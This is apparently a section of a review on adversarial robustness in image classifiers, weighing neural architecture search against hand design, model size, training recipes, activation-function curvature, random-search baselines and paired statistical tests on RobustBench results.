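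*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports rankings that change with the attack. Under the strongest FGSM setting, an undefended network lost 85.6 points of accuracy, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost 72.1, and one trained against FGSM lost 32.6. But when each network's test matched its training, the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks looked the most robust. At one nominal budget, the undefended network lost 23.2 points under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack, so a well-tuned ℓ∞ attack of the same size should do at least as much damage. Either the real budgets differed or the second attack was weak, which may explain the changed ranking.

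### The argument from five AdvRush architectures

Sun and colleagues justify using searched attacks in A3D with the robust accuracies of five architectures, taken from the AdvRush paper. They plot these accuracies under several attacks and argue that stronger attacks rank architectures more accurately, so a search that uses only FGSM or PGD could misjudge which architecture is more robust. When two attacks rank architectures differently, the stronger attack is better evidence. However, they do not measure how often this happens, and five architectures are too few to establish it.

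Ou and colleagues compared seven adversarially trained networks, including AdvRush. AutoAttack and 20-step PGD ranked them in the same order, with one pair tied under both attacks.

A3D's own results support the argument against FGSM but not against PGD. Across the 16 networks with standard training in the main comparison, Spearman's coefficient between FGSM and seven-step PGD is 0.84, and the DARTS network found with FGSM ranks sixth under FGSM but twelfth under PGD. Sun and colleagues also report accuracies under the searched attack for five networks, three hand-designed and two from random search. The searched attack lowered their accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points compared with PGD but left their order unchanged. Replacing FGSM with PGD could therefore have changed which network a search picked, but replacing PGD with the searched attack would have made no difference among these five.

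A3D's choice of training may affect how it ranks architectures more than its choice of attack does. Its random search scores candidates after adversarial training with seven-step PGD, but the final networks appear to have had standard training. In NAS-Bench-201, PGD accuracy after standard training has a correlation of only 0.382 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training at 8/255. A3D's tests use a smaller perturbation budget, where the floor effect should be weaker, but its search could still rank architectures considerably differently from its final test.

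## How much of the gain is due to the architecture

When a searched network beats its baseline under AutoAttack, the gain may come from its wiring, a larger size, better training, good choices that people built into the search space, or a lucky training run. Papers on robust architecture search usually report gains of one to four points, and size or training alone can change robust accuracy by more than that.

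### The leaders on RobustBench

In April and May 2026, the top networks on RobustBench were all hand-designed. The table shows the best entry for each dataset under ℓ∞ attacks, with accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (a transformer) | 78.6 | 59.7 |

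Judging by the architecture names, none of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries or 30 ImageNet entries on RobustBench came from an architecture search. ARNAS, the most robust searched network in Ou and colleagues' comparison, would rank about 70th on CIFAR-10 with its robust accuracy of 52.7%. This is weak evidence against search, because researchers choose whether to submit a network, and ARNAS is tiny and was trained with plain adversarial training.

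The leaderboard also changes slowly. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, nobody changed the leaderboard's code between March and August 2025, and its newest entries date from 2024. It may therefore be missing stronger networks from 2025 or 2026.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only networks that have mostly non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when they classify a picture. Networks built from DARTS operations would qualify. The leaderboard lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, and the two can differ. MeanSparse, an operator added to the activation functions of a finished network, raised the CIFAR-10 leader's accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% under AutoAttack. Under an APGD attack adapted to the modified network with BPDA, its accuracy was only 73.1%, less than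 the original's. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 2.1 points also became a loss of 0.4. A change to the architecture can therefore raise accuracy under AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

### Size

A WideResNet-d-k has d layers and k times as many filters as a basic ResNet. Its number of parameters is roughly

$$N \approx 16{,}000\,(d-4)\,k^2$$

so doubling the depth doubles the size and doubling the width quadruples it. The formula gives 38 million for WideResNet-28-10, which actually has 36.5 million.

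Robust accuracy on RobustBench rises steadily with network size when the training recipe stays the same. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained on one million images from a generative model. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
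| PreActResNet-18 | 11 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.2 | 66.1 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 | 64.6 | – |

With one million images, doubling the parameters adds about 2.4 points between the first two networks, 1.2 between the next two and 0.6 between the last two. The same pattern appears on ImageNet. Four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, reached 49.5%, 52.4%, 56.1% and 57.7% with the same training method, as their parameters grew from about 29 to 200 million.

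*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict robustness from network size, dataset size and the quality of the synthetic images. It reports that the leading methods of the time used more compute than they needed to reach their level of robustness. Size, data and compute need to grow together, and earlier work had often increased one too much relative to the others.

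These slopes give a rough idea of how much of a searched network's lead comes from size. ARNAS beats plain DARTS by 5.9 points under AutoAttack. It has 1.4 times as many parameters (0.4 doublings) and uses 2.3 times as much computation (1.2 doublings). At 2.4 points per doubling, size would explain one to three points of the lead. This estimate extrapolates from much larger networks, and the slope may well be steeper for small ones.

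A direct comparison at equal computation is harder to find. A ResNet-50 in its usual CIFAR-10 form needs about 1.3 billion operations per picture, almost the same as ARNAS. The leaderboard lists one with ordinary adversarial training at 49.3%, so ARNAS leads by 3.4 points with about a fifth of the parameters. However, the two networks came from different groups with different training recipes, and the recipe alone can make more than twice that difference. The same WideResNet-34-10 had 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with Mądry and colleagues' training and 51.7% with Jia and colleagues' baseline.

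Size does not explain everything, since Jung and colleagues' networks were equally large and their mean accuracy still ranged from 21% to about 40%, though after standard training. That range shows the difference between bad and good wiring. There is little evidence on whether a searched network beats a good hand-designed one of the same size.

### The training recipe

The effect of training is clearest when the architecture is held fixed, so the next table compares only WideResNet-70-16 models, using RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10.

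| Training data | Year | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 57.1 |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 64.2 |
| With 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 66.1 |
| With extra real images | 2021 | 66.6 |
| With 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 2023 | 70.7 |

The same architecture gained 13.6 points in three years. Not all of that came from data, since the recipes also differ in augmentation and other settings. The quality of the synthetic images matters more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.3% with 20 million images from the better generator, but 63.4% with 100 million from the older one.

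Without extra training images, WideResNet-34-10's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from Mądry and colleagues' 44.0% to 58.0% in 2022. On ImageNet, the four entries that use the transformer Swin-B range from 38.3% to 56.2% in robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) links the CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images, and strong ImageNet results to larger models such as Swin-L.

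Weight averaging adds less. It keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, which follows the trained weights θ slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the copy is roughly an average of the weights over the last thousand training steps, which smooths out the noise of individual updates. The leaderboard has one like-for-like comparison, a WideResNet-34-R with 61.6% robust accuracy without averaging and 62.5% with it. Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.7 points. The 0.9-point gain in robust accuracy is about as large as the difference between AdvRush and the same search without its curvature penalty.

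Longer training can help or hurt, because adversarially trained networks overfit late. Extra images probably help partly by delaying the overfitting. A search paper that trains every network for a fixed number of epochs may therefore favour whichever architecture peaks near the end.

Most searches for robust architectures compare networks trained with one simple recipe, seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with no extra data. This makes the comparison fair within a paper, but leaves open whether the ranking would hold under a modern recipe. In the AdvRush supplement, stronger weight decay alone changed the ranking, and adding 50 million images is a much bigger change to the recipe. Large datasets may also favour larger networks, because a small network cannot fit them.

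### Rules for designing by hand

Researchers can also improve an architecture by changing one property at a time and keeping what helps. Huang and colleagues did this for WideResNets in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), and found that more parameters do not always help and that a smaller last stage can improve robustness. The WideResNet-34-R above comes from that work. The leaderboard has no ordinary WideResNet with the same training, so the WideResNet-34-R's score does not show how much the architectural changes add.

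Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, propose three rules for CNNs:

- keep depth and width within a certain ratio;
- begin the network with overlapping convolutions instead of cutting the picture into separate patches;
- build the blocks with a smooth activation function and with squeeze-and-excitation, a unit that strengthens some channels and weakens others depending on the picture.

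They report gains of 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4 to 9 on ImageNet. In the one comparison RobustBench allows at the largest scale, a WideResNet-70-16 redesigned by these rules has 71.07% robust accuracy and the ordinary version has 70.69%. Both were trained with 50 million synthetic images. The difference is 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images, so the rules may matter less when a network is already very large and has plenty of training data.

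Other work supports the rule about the first layers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that replacing the patch-cutting layer with convolutions made networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Under their recipe, the choice between a transformer and a CNN mattered little. ViT-B kept 54.7% accuracy under attack, and ConvNeXt-B, a CNN of about the same size, kept 56.1%.

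### The curvature of the activation function

Hand design can also change the activation function, the simple non-linear step between convolutions. ReLU, the usual choice, has a sharp corner at zero. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied smooth functions whose bend at zero they could adjust. One of their three forms is

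$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}, \qquad \max \sigma_\alpha'' = \sigma_\alpha''(0) = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

With α = 1, this is Swish, a common activation function with a maximum second derivative of 0.5. As α grows, the curve bends more sharply and approaches ReLU, whose second derivative is infinite at zero.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole-number α from 1 to 50 and each of the three forms, using the same adversarial training method. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose until the maximum second derivative reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. Below 15, the three forms gave almost the same curve when plotted against the second derivative, although they differed at equal α. The peak was in the same range for WideResNet-28-10, for CIFAR-100 and for two other training methods.

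| Activation function | Maximum second derivative | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4 | 43.1 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5 | 48.1 |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2 | 51.4 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9 | 51.7 |
| Form above with α = 14 | 7.0 | 87.2 | 54.8 |

The gain over ReLU is 3.4 points, as large as the gains of most searches. It may be smaller, because the leaderboard lists 52.5% for a ResNet-18 trained with the same method, 1.1 points above the ReLU baseline here. Curvature alone does not explain robustness, since ELU is more curved than Swish or GELU but much less robust.

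Yu and colleagues explain the peak through the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, not the pixels. For a weight w in a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the diagonal entry is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} = \big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

where x is the input to the weight, z the hidden unit's input, v its output weight, f the network's output and y the target. Suppose v = x = 1, the error f − y is 0.5 and z is zero. The first term is 0.25 for any α. The second is 0.25 for Swish and 3.5 for α = 14. Errors stay large in adversarial training, so the activation function has a strong influence on how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. Sharply bent minima tend to generalise worse.

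Yu and colleagues' explanation fits high curvature better than low curvature. They argue that a small second derivative limits what the network can express. But σ_α(x) equals σ₁(αx)/α, so a network with one α can, in principle, reproduce a network with another by rescaling its internal values, and the learned scales in batch normalisation allow this. The effect must then come from how training proceeds. They also measured the Hessian on networks trained in the standard way, so its low point between 4 and 10 is indirect evidence about adversarial training.

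Most architecture searches could not have found this improvement. White and colleagues note that in nearly all popular search spaces, each operation comes with a fixed activation function and normalisation.

### Random search and random seeds

A search method deserves credit only for what it adds to random choice. Random search is a strong opponent for a simple reason. If it tries n architectures, the chance that at least one is among the best fraction p of the space is

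$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A random search with 150 tries has a 95% chance of finding an architecture in the top 2% and a 78% chance of finding one in the top 1%, whether the space holds thousands of architectures or 10¹⁸. A more sophisticated method can beat it by a wide margin only if architectures within the top 1% or 2% differ considerably in performance. In NAS-RobBench-201 they do not, and random search came within about 1.2 points of the best network.

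Part of the reason is that people design the search space. White and colleagues note that good networks are easy to find in a small space with many hand-picked decisions, while a large space takes longer to search but may contain something new. The popular spaces borrow heavily from the best manual designs, so a random DARTS cell already contains much of what people know about network design. For robust accuracy in the DARTS space, the fairest baseline would be several random cells with the same number of parameters and the same adversarial training as the searched cell, but papers rarely include it. A3D does include a random search, which achieved half of the best network's lead over ResNet-18.

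Training results also vary with the random starting weights and the order of the images, but few papers measure this variation for adversarially trained networks. Wu and colleagues trained each architecture with three seeds, but A3D gives a single figure per architecture, and Yu and colleagues trained each setting once to limit computation. In Yu and colleagues' results, the three forms of activation function kept 54.6%, 54.8% and 54.5% at a maximum second derivative of 7. If the forms are equivalent, these are three runs of one network, and their standard deviation of about 0.16 points is a rough estimate of the variation from training.

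Scores vary more between papers than between seeds. For example, two published AutoAttack scores for RobNet-free differ by 1.6 points. Differences in laboratories' set-ups therefore seem to matter more than the seed, and averaging over seeds within one laboratory would not remove them.

The selection effect applies to training noise too. If ten architectures are equally good and each is trained once, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations of the training noise above their average, or 0.8 points if the standard deviation is 0.5 points. Retraining the chosen network with new seeds removes this bias, since the first run's luck does not carry over.

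### Comparing two networks on the same pictures

Two networks attacked on the same test pictures tend to fail on the same difficult ones, and a paired test uses this. Suppose networks A and B face the same attack on 1,000 pictures, with these invented results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 480 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 440 |

A has 53.0% robust accuracy and B has 51.0%. If each network had faced its own 1,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference would be

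$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{1000} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points, and a lead of two points would mean nothing. But 920 of the pictures give no information about which network is better, because both networks got them right or both got them wrong. McNemar's test looks only at the 80 on which the networks disagree. If they were equally robust, each of these pictures would be as likely to favour A as B. With b for the pictures only A gets right and c for those only B gets right,

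$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{50-30}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 2.2$$

A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so A is probably better on pictures of this kind. This result depends on how many pictures both classifiers get right. If only A were right on 180 pictures and only B on 160, the accuracies would still be 53.0% and 51.0%, but z would be 1.1, and a gap this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

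The same calculation applies to the 0.38-point lead of the redesigned WideResNet-70-16. If the two networks disagree on 8% of the 10,000 test pictures, z is 38/√800, or 1.3, and the lead could easily be chance. If they disagree on 3%, z is 2.2, and chance is a less likely explanation. Published accuracies don't include the disagreement rate, but Croce and colleagues provide many of the listed networks for download, so anyone can attack both networks and count the disagreements.

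McNemar's test accounts only for random variation in the choice of test images. Comparing two architectures, rather than two particular trained networks, also needs several training runs of each. A comparison of one searched network with ten baselines should also use a lower p-value threshold for each test, because ten comparisons give ten chances of a lucky result.

### Where search has a better case

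The leaders on RobustBench are too large for most small devices. WideResNet-94-16 has about 366 million parameters, which take up 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, while ARNAS needs 18 megabytes. Apart from one compressed network, the smallest architecture in the top 50 for CIFAR-10 is PreActResNet-18, with 11 million parameters. Researchers have tested their design rules mostly on networks of that size or larger, so someone who needs a robust network with two million parameters has little guidance.

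Search is also useful when a network must run within a fixed hardware limit. The best depth, width and filter size depend on how quickly a particular chip runs each operation. A general rule about ratios cannot account for this, but a search can measure the delay of each candidate and reject the slow ones. White and colleagues report that searched networks have already outperformed manual designs in clean accuracy, in settings that include less studied datasets and limits on memory or time per image. The results for robustness are mixed, since ProARD beat a separately trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

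New kinds of operation are another case, since nobody has yet worked out rules for them. Yu and colleagues' study was a small search over 150 settings along one dimension that a person had chosen, and a program could search several such dimensions at once. However, a wider set of operations increases the risk of hidden gradients.

Scale alone is unlikely to make architecture irrelevant. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, people matched the original labels on only about 90% of the images altered by AutoAttack, because some of the changes had made those labels wrong. The best network scores about 16 points lower. Doubling the number of parameters adds 1.2 points, and less for the largest networks, so closing the gap through size would take more than 10,000 times as many parameters. The paper concludes that progress needs more efficient training algorithms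 and better architectures.
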